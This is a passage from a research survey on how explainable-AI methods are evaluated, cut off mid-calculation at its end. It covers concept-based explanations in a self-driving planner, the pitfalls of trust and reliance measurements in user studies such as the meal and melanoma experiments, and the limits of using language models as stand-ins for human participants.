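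Surprising events are where an explanation has the most room to help, because people can predict ordinary driving without one. Suppose concepts raise accuracy from 40% to 60% in surprising situations and make no difference otherwise. If one situation in 50 is surprising, average accuracy rises by only

0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points.

Averaging results over normal driving would hide a benefit that matters a great deal to a safety driver, but a study made up mainly of surprises would exaggerate how often the dashboard is useful.

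The 99 people judged recordings made on public roads while a human drove the car. They were not controlling a vehicle, and reacting too late had no consequences. A driver at 50 km/h who spends two seconds reading the display travels 28 metres. According to the project's website, as described by The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. The website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. None of the studies measured whether the explanations prevent crashes.

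### How a weak detector can still help

The concept classifier made many mistakes. On scenes held back from training, Kenny and colleagues found an average precision of 0.23 (the share of detections that were correct) and an average recall of 0.77 across the concepts of both versions. For a concept with exactly these values, 100 real cases would produce 77 correct detections, 23 misses and

77 / 0.23 − 77 = 258 false alarms.

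A common summary of the two measures is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which would be 0.35 for this concept. The average of the concepts' own F1 scores was 0.31. The scores varied widely, from 0.82 for "slow" to practically zero for "cyclist". These figures date from before the publication in *Nature*, but The Rundown notes that the published validation results also contain errors in concept classification. MIT News, by contrast, says the large dataset allows CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

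This inaccurate display could still help people predict the car because it showed the estimates the planner acted on. The F1 score measures only whether a concept matches the road, not whether it matches what the planner acts on. Near the traffic cone, there was no stopped vehicle, but "approaching stopped vehicle" was still a useful clue to the car's behaviour because the planner used the same false estimate to choose its trajectory. A perfectly accurate detector outside the planner would have shown no stopped vehicle, and the driver would have blamed the cone.

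The F1 score for the cyclist concept fits this account. If no information about cyclists reaches the planner, a classifier that uses the planner's internal numbers can't detect them, so its failure reveals the planner's fault. The concept would also have stayed low on the display near almost any cyclist. The driver therefore learned a general fact about this planner, and watching the display longer would have added little.

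Accuracy still matters for two reasons. First, someone who reads the display as a description of the road could look for a pedestrian who isn't there, or stop believing the warnings after too many false alarms. Second, the concepts may not mean to the planner what their labels suggest. CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, although it scores 146 trajectories from only eight or ten concepts that are often inaccurate. One possible explanation is that the graded values carry information beyond their labels, as *UFO* noted of its unrestricted numbers. A value labelled "pedestrian" might also reflect the width of the road, and a driver who took the label literally would predict the wrong reaction.

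The claim of faithfulness also applies only to the main version of CW-Net, in which the planner has to use the concepts. Kenny and colleagues built a second version that runs the concept classifier beside the original planner, which stays in control. That version is simpler to add to an existing car, but its concepts don't influence the trajectory. If it showed a stopped vehicle near the cone, the planner might have stopped for a different reason, in which case the driver's new theory would be wrong too.

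## Trust, confidence and preference

The safety driver trusted the car less after learning that the planner barely registered cyclists, and with good reason. A study that counts higher trust as a success would have scored that explanation as a failure. Researchers often report a rise in trust as a good result, although they use "trust" for several different measurements.

### Four measurements

In questionnaires, people report how much they trust a model. Furby and colleagues instead measured trust by agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. Confidence is how sure people are of their own answer. A doctor may be confident because the model's answer matched her diagnosis, or because she is sure the model is wrong. Preference is a choice between explanations, and people may prefer one just because it is quicker to read.

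*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show through their actions. It notes that researchers have paid more attention to measuring perceived trust.

None of the four measurements shows whether people trust a model at the right times. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

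| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 | 6 | 70% | 64 + 14 = 78% |
| With explanations | 68 | 16 | 84% | 68 + 4 = 72% |
| Copying every answer | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 + 0 = 80% |

With explanations, people agree with the model more often, but most of the extra agreement is with wrong answers, so appropriate reliance falls by 6 points. The appropriate reliance score can also mislead on its own, so readers need the first two columns as well. In the last row, someone who copies every answer gets the best score without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model is usually right.

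### What the questionnaires ask

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a widely used trust scale for explainable AI. People rate how strongly they agree with eight statements, which cover, among other things, whether the tool is reliable and predictable, whether they are wary of it, and whether it does better than a novice. They rate the tool's predictability without having to make any predictions.

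The scale measures an overall impression, so two people can give the same ratings even if one accepts mainly the model's correct answers and the other accepts every answer. A higher score isn't always better, because someone who knows that a model is wrong a fifth of the time shouldn't agree that it is always reliable. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* adds that the scale doesn't by itself measure the effect of an explanation. To measure that, researchers need a comparison group without the explanation.

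Trust scales may also measure something other than trust. Hoffman and colleagues discuss an older scale by Madsen and Gregor, which divides trust into reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. People answer its items very consistently (its reliability coefficient is 0.94 out of 1), but this doesn't show that their trust is deserved. Hoffman and colleagues also note that the scale could be said to measure people's picture of how the system works as much as their trust in it. An explanation that makes a model seem easier to understand could therefore raise the score even if people relied on the model no more than before.

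The System Causability Scale, introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), asks about the explanation instead of the model. It is meant to show quickly whether an explanation suits its purpose. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations", and

score = sum of the ten ratings / 50.

*APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that explains warnings about phishing emails, used this scale and describes the scores as running from 0 to 1. But the lowest possible score is 10/50 = 0.2. Someone who chooses the middle answer every time gets 0.6, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that users liked the explanations. In the original paper's example, a single doctor rated a tool for estimating heart risk at 0.86.

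The scale can't detect an explanation that is convincing but wrong. One of its statements is "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", so a user who overlooks an inconsistency gives a higher score than one who notices it. None of the statements is about whether the model's answer was right.

### When preferences reverse

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether trust and preference predict how well people decide. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. One listed the main ingredients it had recognised, much like a list of concepts without weights, and the other showed four photos of meals it had identified as similar. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals,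 including one where it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

In one group, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would make with an AI's help. Another 102 people made those decisions themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations and explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the study.

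| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Average trust rating (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred the examples, while people who made the decisions preferred the ingredients. The first group had been asked which AI they would rather use to judge the fat content of meals, which was the second group's task, but their answers didn't match the preferences of people who had done it. This is a reason for caution about the preference for 8 to 32 concepts, since those participants also chose after predicting a model's output.

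The preferred explanation was also the less safe one. When the AI was right, decision-makers were 78% accurate with examples and 81% with ingredients, which isn't a significant difference. When it was wrong, they were 63% accurate with examples and only 48% with ingredients (p = .01). Because the question had only two possible answers, this means that people followed 37% of the wrong recommendations with examples and 52% with ingredients. Overall accuracy almost hides the problem:

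examples: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74%,

ingredients: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 73%.

Explanations of either kind helped overall. Participants' accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations, though they would have reached 75% by copying every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples. In the prediction task, they had to work through the explanations, so they liked the easier kind. When making their own decisions, they could skip a demanding explanation and go along with the AI. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely. However, most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may have differed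 from the online participants in other ways.

Only the explanations in the decision task included the AI's recommendation, so the reversal may not be due to the task alone. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

### Dermatologists and melanoma criteria

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) collected all the measurements except preference from 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Their model is a concept bottleneck model with a very simple second half. It first detects criteria that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two.

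The clinicians diagnosed the same images first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation, with at least two weeks between rounds. The explanation listed the criteria the model had found, outlined the relevant regions of the image and described the evidence as strong or weak. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles.

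| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnoses improved accuracy significantly, but the explanations added less than a point (p = .34). Explanations significantly increased agreement with the model. They may also have increased agreement with wrong diagnoses, but the 95% interval for that change runs from −1.2 to +10.9 points.

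The 63% figure helps to interpret *HIVE*, in which participants accepted more than half of a model's wrong predictions about birds but no group worked without explanations. In the diagnosis study, even specialists often agreed with wrong diagnoses before seeing any explanation. Some of this agreement must come from images that mislead both people and models.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, both significant increases. But the averages in the paper imply that, on scales from 1 to 10, trust rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or 3% to 4% each. The larger figures seem to be averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 (+100%) and another from 8 to 4 (−50%), the average percentage change is +25%, although the average rating is still 6.

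The trust ratings partly reflected whether clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians diagnosed each image themselves and rated their trust in the model's diagnosis. The average rating was 7.55 when the two diagnoses matched and 4.80 when they didn't. Trust was practically the same whether the model had strong evidence (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96), even though the explanation showed which it was. Clinicians apparently didn't use this information when deciding how much to trust a diagnosis.

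Clinicians also tended to trust a melanoma diagnosis more if the model's reasons matched those they had chosen when working alone (a correlation of 0.23). This is sensible if their reasons were good, but an explanation that repeats a clinician's mistake may also increase trust. For harmless moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The model's most common reason in those cases was that the mole merely resembled a melanoma, and many clinicians didn't accept this.

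The gains are hard to attribute to the explanations because everyone saw the explanations last, when they were diagnosing the same images for the third time. Confidence might have risen anyway, and a group that received the diagnosis without an explanation in the last two phases would have shown by how much. The study also can't separate the effect of the named criteria from that of the outlined regions or the information about the strength of the evidence.

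### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation within each decision. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles that required finding the missing part of a pattern. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text by a language model or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each step. None of the explanations was concept-based.

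| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. Confidence also affects reliance. The least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer, compared with 36% for the most confident. High confidence protects people from the AI's mistakes if it is justified, but otherwise makes them reject good advice.

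Two larger experiments measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Finding the right answer was harder than rejecting the AI's answer because the questions had more than two options. The AI was right on six of each person's ten questions.

People solving visual puzzles recovered from 16.2% of errors when they saw a language model's explanations, and from 37.5% when they saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option. However, Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in error recovery across the four kinds of AI support they compared (p = .055). Each group had only 20 people, and the groups solved different sets of puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

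On questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, explanations by a language model helped people most. People who saw them recovered from 47.5% of errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5%. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed significantly between the groups, but they give the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying error. The accuracy advantage is clearer because separate comparisons with each of the other groups confirm it.

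On the LSAT questions, the explanations that helped most also received the highest ratings for understanding and clarity. People can check the logic of a written argument about a verbal problem as they read it, but for a visual puzzle they first have to translate the words back into shapes. The language model had also written a short explanation for every answer option, which may have given people a reason to choose a different one.

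Other recent results with language models are less encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. After they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They rated the AI's own reasoning traces lowest and explanations written afterwards, independently of that reasoning, highest. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at recognising wrong answers.

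### Length and trust

None of the earlier studies shows whether longer concept-based explanations change trust. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked about preference rather than trust, Panousis and Marcos compared models that differed in more than explanation length, and Bogani and colleagues compared showing six concepts only with showing none.

In a second melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists only the explanation in which the model was most confident. The earlier study had shown all the criteria that the model predicted. This time, explanations raised balanced accuracy significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations in the earlier study may have confused people.

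Neither study tested this suggestion, and the second also differed from the first in having a more accurate model and no longer asking participants to rate their confidence and trust. The two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, are also too uncertain to show that the shorter explanation worked better. Judging by the published p-values, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −1 to +5 points. Without trust ratings, the second study can't show whether the shorter explanation changed trust.

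Longer lists could plausibly affect trust in either direction. They may look more thorough, which would raise trust even if the additional concepts had little influence on the answer. They also give users more chances to see a mistake. If one listed concept in ten is visibly wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a list contains at least one mistake is

3 concepts: 1 − 0.9³ = 27%,

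16 concepts: 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%.

If people lost trust whenever they saw a wrong concept, they would distrust most answers that came with 16 concepts, including most of the correct ones. Seeing a wrong concept helps people decide when to trust the model only if wrong concepts are more common when the answer is wrong.

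## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

In automated simulatability, a language model called the simulator replaces the human participant. It reads the explanations and predicts the explained model's output. Some researchers use this method because comparing many conditions requires too many people. Comparing lists of 3, 8 and 16 concepts takes three groups of participants, and doing so for every combination of five discovery methods and two ways of naming the concepts takes 30. Ramaswamy and colleagues had only four groups, and even those were too small to detect a difference of a few points.

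Language models are much cheaper to use than human participants. *ConSim* ran about 24,000 prompts through GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7. With one person per prompt, the same comparison would have needed about twenty times as many participants as Colin and colleagues recruited.

### What the simulator reads and predicts

The models explained in *ConSim* classify short texts, such as biographies by occupation or tweets by emotion. An algorithm discovers the concepts, so they have no names at first. One naming method lists the five words that activate a concept most strongly. The other chooses from labels suggested by OpenAI's o1 model.

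In the published example, the model sorts biographies into ten occupations and the algorithm has found 20 concepts. The prompt contains:

- the task and the names of the occupations
- 15 of the concepts, each as five words, such as "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth"
- the most important concepts for each occupation, with signs from "− −" to "+ +"
- biographies with the model's predictions
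- in some versions, the concepts that contributed to each prediction.

The simulator then predicts the model's labels for new biographies, which come without explanations because these could reveal the answers. Each full test uses 20 texts for learning and 20 for evaluation, and the model misclassifies half of the 40.

The concepts can reveal something that a reader wouldn't guess. In the example, both the dental concept and one described as "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india" count towards "dentist". A simulator that used the second concept would expect the model to mistake some Indian doctors for dentists. Simulatability tests are meant to reward this kind of knowledge.

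The main baseline is the same prompt without concepts. Another baseline treats each of the network's neurons as a concept, to test whether the discovery algorithm improves on using the neurons directly.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so *ConSim* ranks the methods by how often each outscores the others under the same conditions. A method earns two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the margin, so its rank doesn't show how much better it is. For example, if method A scores 60%, 70% and 50% in three tests and method B scores 55%, 70% and 65%, each earns three points and they rank equally, although B's average score is about 3 percentage points higher.

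The table also shows the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from the prompts without concepts. The five algorithms differ in how they break activations down into concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation, for example, does not allow negative amounts of a concept.

| Source of the concepts | Rank | Difference from no concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 1 | +7.6 |
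| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | +3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | +3.5 |
| Single neurons | 4 | +2.1 |
| No concepts | 5 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | −2.8 |

NMF's lead is smaller than it looks, because the method needs non-negative activations and so ran on only two of the five explained models. In tests that included both NMF and single neurons, NMF scored only 1.0 point higher on average, and single neurons ranked first on one of the two models. The five-word descriptions did better than o1's labels overall.

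Two of Google's Gemini models produced similar rankings on a subset of the tests. No people took part. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which language models' results correlated with those of human participants, but acknowledges there is no proof that people would rank these methods the same way.

### Real and hidden class names

Most of the benefit from concepts appeared only when the researchers hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". The next table shows the change in accuracy from adding concepts, in percentage points, for the three best algorithms.

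| Concepts added to | Real class names | Hidden class names |
|---|---|---|
| The task description alone | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| The task description and examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |

*ConSim* suggests that when GPT-4o-mini was given the real names, it classified the biographies itself instead of using the concepts. Hiding the names was supposed to prevent this.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026 with the same first author, Antonin Poché, examined both versions of the test. It used new explained models, six datasets and, for the main analysis, Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of NMF did better than no explanation, while the other two algorithms stayed near the bottom. The follow-up then analysed how the simulators had reached their scores.

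### Right answers without the explanation

Simulators that received only the task description and the real class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They had seen no concepts and none of the model's predictions. Because the model was wrong on half of the texts, even a simulator that matched every correct prediction would need to match a share x of the errors, where

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x = 0.7, so x = 0.4.

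The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes without any information about the model, probably because some texts mislead most readers. For example, both the simulator and the explained model may classify a surgeon's biography as a physician's if it mentions only a clinic and its patients. Balancing right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did for people, doesn't remove this advantage.

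On IMDB film reviews, the simulators matched the explained model's predictions only 45% to 53% of the time. Without examples to learn from, they gave the true label more than 90% of the time. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the model's output, and they scored about 50% because the model was right on half of the reviews.

The content of the explanation often made little difference to the simulator's score. For a group of medical occupations, one algorithm described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The simulator averaged 71.2% with either explanation. Explicitly instructing it to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

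Across the datasets, concepts usually raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points for three of the four simulators, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to do worse with explanations. The three that benefited also gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Similar rankings from several simulators are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulators may rely on the same knowledge of the task and the same shortcut.

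### A control that leaks the labels

Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. A simulator that reads "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" beside "Class_3" can work out that Class_3 means dentist and then classify the biographies as before. It doesn't need the concept about India, which is the part of the explanation that shows something unexpected about the model.

To measure this effect, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used a deliberately empty explanation in which each class's only concept was its own name. For example, it gave the simulator the meaning of Class_0 as "surgeon", but no information about how the model recognises surgeons. When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every real method, scoring 13.8 points more than no explanation and 2.2 points more than the sparse autoencoder. When the real names were shown, it gained only 0.2 points, which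 wasn't significant.

The sparse autoencoder's own gain with hidden names was therefore 13.8 − 2.2 = 11.6 points, which is less than the gain from a simple key to the labels. Some of the 11.6 points may come from knowledge of the model, but the test can't show how much. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "teeth" reveals "dentist" just as well.

The tests with real names don't have this problem, and the sparse autoencoder still ranked first in them. It beat the other five sources of concepts by 1.3 to 1.8 points, and all five differences were significant. This small advantage, measured with one simulator, is all that remains of the earlier ranking. The much larger differences under hidden names can't be taken as evidence that some explanations describe the model better than others.

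In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The four simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it might also be better at solving the task without them. The paper recommends including more of the model's errors, a baseline that leaks the labels, several simulators, and tasks that general knowledge can't solve. Lage and colleagues gave human participants such a task, about invented aliens.

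### People and language models on the same questions

*ConSim* and its follow-up had no human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, tested both people and language models. It used models' own explanations of their answers instead of concept-based explanations, so it shows only how much a language model standing in for people can differ from them on a related task.

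In the counterfactual simulation task, participants predicted how a model would answer follow-ups to yes-or-no questions it had already answered. For example, the model had answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and participants predicted its answer if the Oscars were altered to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The 28 participants, all student volunteers, worked on 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each, first without explanations and then with them. Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, made the same kind of prediction on a larger set.

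Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points, compared with about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But people had to answer every question, while the language models could decline to answer, and the researchers counted each refusal as a mistake. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by leading it to guess instead of declining.

The published results allow a rough correction. The table shows GPT-4.1's average results across the seven kinds of follow-up, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. The fourth row is based on the assumption that GPT-4.1 would have been right on half of the questions it declined.

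| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: questions answered | 64.1% | 81.3% | +17.2 |
| GPT-4.1: correct, refusals counted as wrong | 54.0% | 69.9% | +15.9 |
| GPT-4.1: correct among those answered | 84.0% | 85.8% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1: correct if it had guessed the rest | 72.0% | 79.3% | +7.3 |
| People: correct, no refusals allowed | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

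About half of the published gain disappears if GPT-4.1 has to guess. The remaining gain of 7.3 points is still larger than people's gain, but the two groups answered different numbers of questions, and people also saw explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

People and language models also seemed to benefit on different kinds of follow-up. When the follow-up included extra facts, people gained 6 points, their largest gain, and GPT-4.1 gained 1. When it changed a word such as "all" to "some", GPT-4.1 gained 23 points, its largest gain, and people gained 2. Each human figure comes from only 100 predictions per condition, so this contrast is uncertain. If it is real, a designer who relied on GPT-4.1 would improve the explanations for the wrong kinds of follow-up.

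The most direct comparison is how often people and language models gave the same answer, which the paper reports as 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures match the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 averaged 56.6% in both cases, so the stronger model agreed with people no more often.

Two coins would agree 50% of the time, and two good predictors agree more often simply because both are often right. Suppose people are right 62% of the time and a language model 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on

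0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.25 = 56%

of the questions, almost exactly the figure for GPT-4.1. There is little sign here that it made the mistakes people make, which a stand-in would have to do.

### Why simulators are a poor test of length

In the available results, longer explanations do almost no harm to the predictions of language models used as simulators. In *ConSim*, the number of concepts an algorithm extracted was almost uncorrelated with its score (−0.08), and the number shown in the prompt was weakly and positively correlated with it (0.20). In a June 2026 study of explanations in words, Hong and Roth had GPT-5 mini predict other models' answers to questions about a passage. Pointing out the most influential sentence raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 13.8 points, and pointing out the top three raised it by 16.9. Tests like these would give a designer little reason to limit the number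 of concepts in an explanation.

People may stop reading an explanation before the end because they are tired or want to earn more per hour. In the checklist study, participants overlooked a larger share of the concepts as the list grew, and they spent more time on each photo. A language model used as a simulator doesn't get tired or hurry for money. In the newer version of the test, each prediction is a separate request, so the last is made under the same conditions as the first. Every prompt includes the full explanation, while a person may have to remember it or find their place again after looking at the input.

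*ConSim* and its follow-up also used only texts, so they did not test the hardest part of the checklist task, which is noticing things like a floor or a half-hidden bed in a photo. Even a simulator that accepts images may miss different things than a person would.

Layout affects simulators' scores too, but a layout that helps simulators may not help people. *ConSim* showed concept importance as plus and minus signs because language models can be poor at comparing numbers and because the signs worked best in preliminary tests. The follow-up study placed each text beside its label, replaced the signs with words and asked for one prediction at a time. Scores rose significantly for eight of the ten kinds of prompt.

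Researchers could imitate human lapses by randomly deleting some concepts before the simulator reads them. But they would have to decide how many to delete from a list of 8 and how many from a list of 32. Those numbers largely determine the result, and they have to come from experiments with people.

### Questions that simulators can answer

Researchers can use a simulator to check a test before recruiting participants. If the simulator scores 70% from the class names alone, people who know the subject may also do well without the explanations, and the researchers should choose harder items. The label-leaking baseline can also reveal a flaw in the design at this stage.

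Simulators can also help show whether an explanation contains information specific to the model it explains. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of that model and of others. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the task, which would help with any model. Researchers could run the same test with concepts by showing the simulator another classifier's list. If that list helped as much as the right one, the gain couldn't come from information specific to the explained classifier.

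With these controls in place, researchers can use simulators to narrow dozens of explanation methods to a few worth testing on people. It is reasonable to drop a method if several simulators do worse with it than with no explanation, although people might have found it useful.

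## How these studies go wrong, and how to design a better one

Most explanation methods are never tested on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database, of which only 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation method on people.

The team first searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers. Three people then checked each paper for an experiment in which people tested the proposed method. They set aside 16 papers as off topic and found no such experiment in 109 others. Some of those 109 only compared explanations with existing human labels, and some argued that a method needed no test because it was explainable by design.

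The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search phrases didn't include "user study", so the team would have missed any paper whose abstract used only that term. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. If all of these were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%. An earlier review, summarised in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found user studies in 22% of 312 papers. The reviews behind the 0.7% and 22% figures selected papers differently, so neither figure holds for the whole field, but both found user studies in only a minority of papers.

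Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found studies that asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

### When the explanation is at fault

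A participant can read an explanation correctly and still mispredict the model if the explanation is wrong about it. One source of error is the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice with the same method, once using the ADE20k dataset (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). The table shows the concepts with the largest coefficients.

| Class | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
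|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A participant given the second explanation of "cornfield" would look for a dog. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photos often show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view. The sofa, which counted against "bedroom" in the 37-concept explanation, seems to count in its favour here.

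Other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. One that names single neurons after concepts gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names on the two datasets, or 69 according to the paper's appendix. TCAV produced almost unrelated directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The directions still detected their concepts reasonably well.

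Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the classifier each dataset could explain at best. They retrained the classifier's last layer to reproduce the original predictions, using only images from the probe dataset. This layer could use everything the network had detected in an image, which is more information than an explanation limited to labelled concepts has, but it matched the original predictions only 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal.

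Concepts are also often harder for a network to learn than the classes they explain. The researchers trained a simple detector for each concept and measured its average precision, which is high if images that contain the concept rank above images that don't. They normalised it so that rare and common concepts were comparable. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In one explanation of "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, the scores of the five main concepts ranged from 39.9% (toilet) to 9.6% (screen door). A network is unlikely to use screen doors to recognise bathrooms if it can hardly detect them.

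This comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained solely to recognise them. Each concept detector was only a linear layer added to the trained network, and some concepts had barely more than ten example images. The gap may therefore understate how much information the network contains about the concepts.

Discovered concepts avoid the need for labels, but they can be unfaithful too. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven discovery methods in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, which appeared at CVPR in 2026. They began with the sum that a user would have to work out:

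score for a class = Σ (importance of each concept × its strength in the image).

They then compared the resulting scores with the model's own scores for every class. Some earlier measures instead used the concepts to rebuild the network's activations and ran those through the network's last layer, which no user could do. One such measure gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances, because the calculation never used the importances.

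Kumar and Ahuja converted both sets of scores to probabilities and calculated

error = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i and qᵢ is the probability that follows from the explanation. The error is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. The table shows four methods on a classifier of 101 kinds of object. The other three had errors between 0.63 and 0.93.

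| Method | Same top class as the model | Error over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

An explanation can thus give the right top class almost every time and still misrepresent the model. Suppose a model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.55, "living room" 0.40 and "kitchen" 0.05, while the explanation implies 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The error is

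½ × (0.35 + 0.38 + 0.03) = 0.38,

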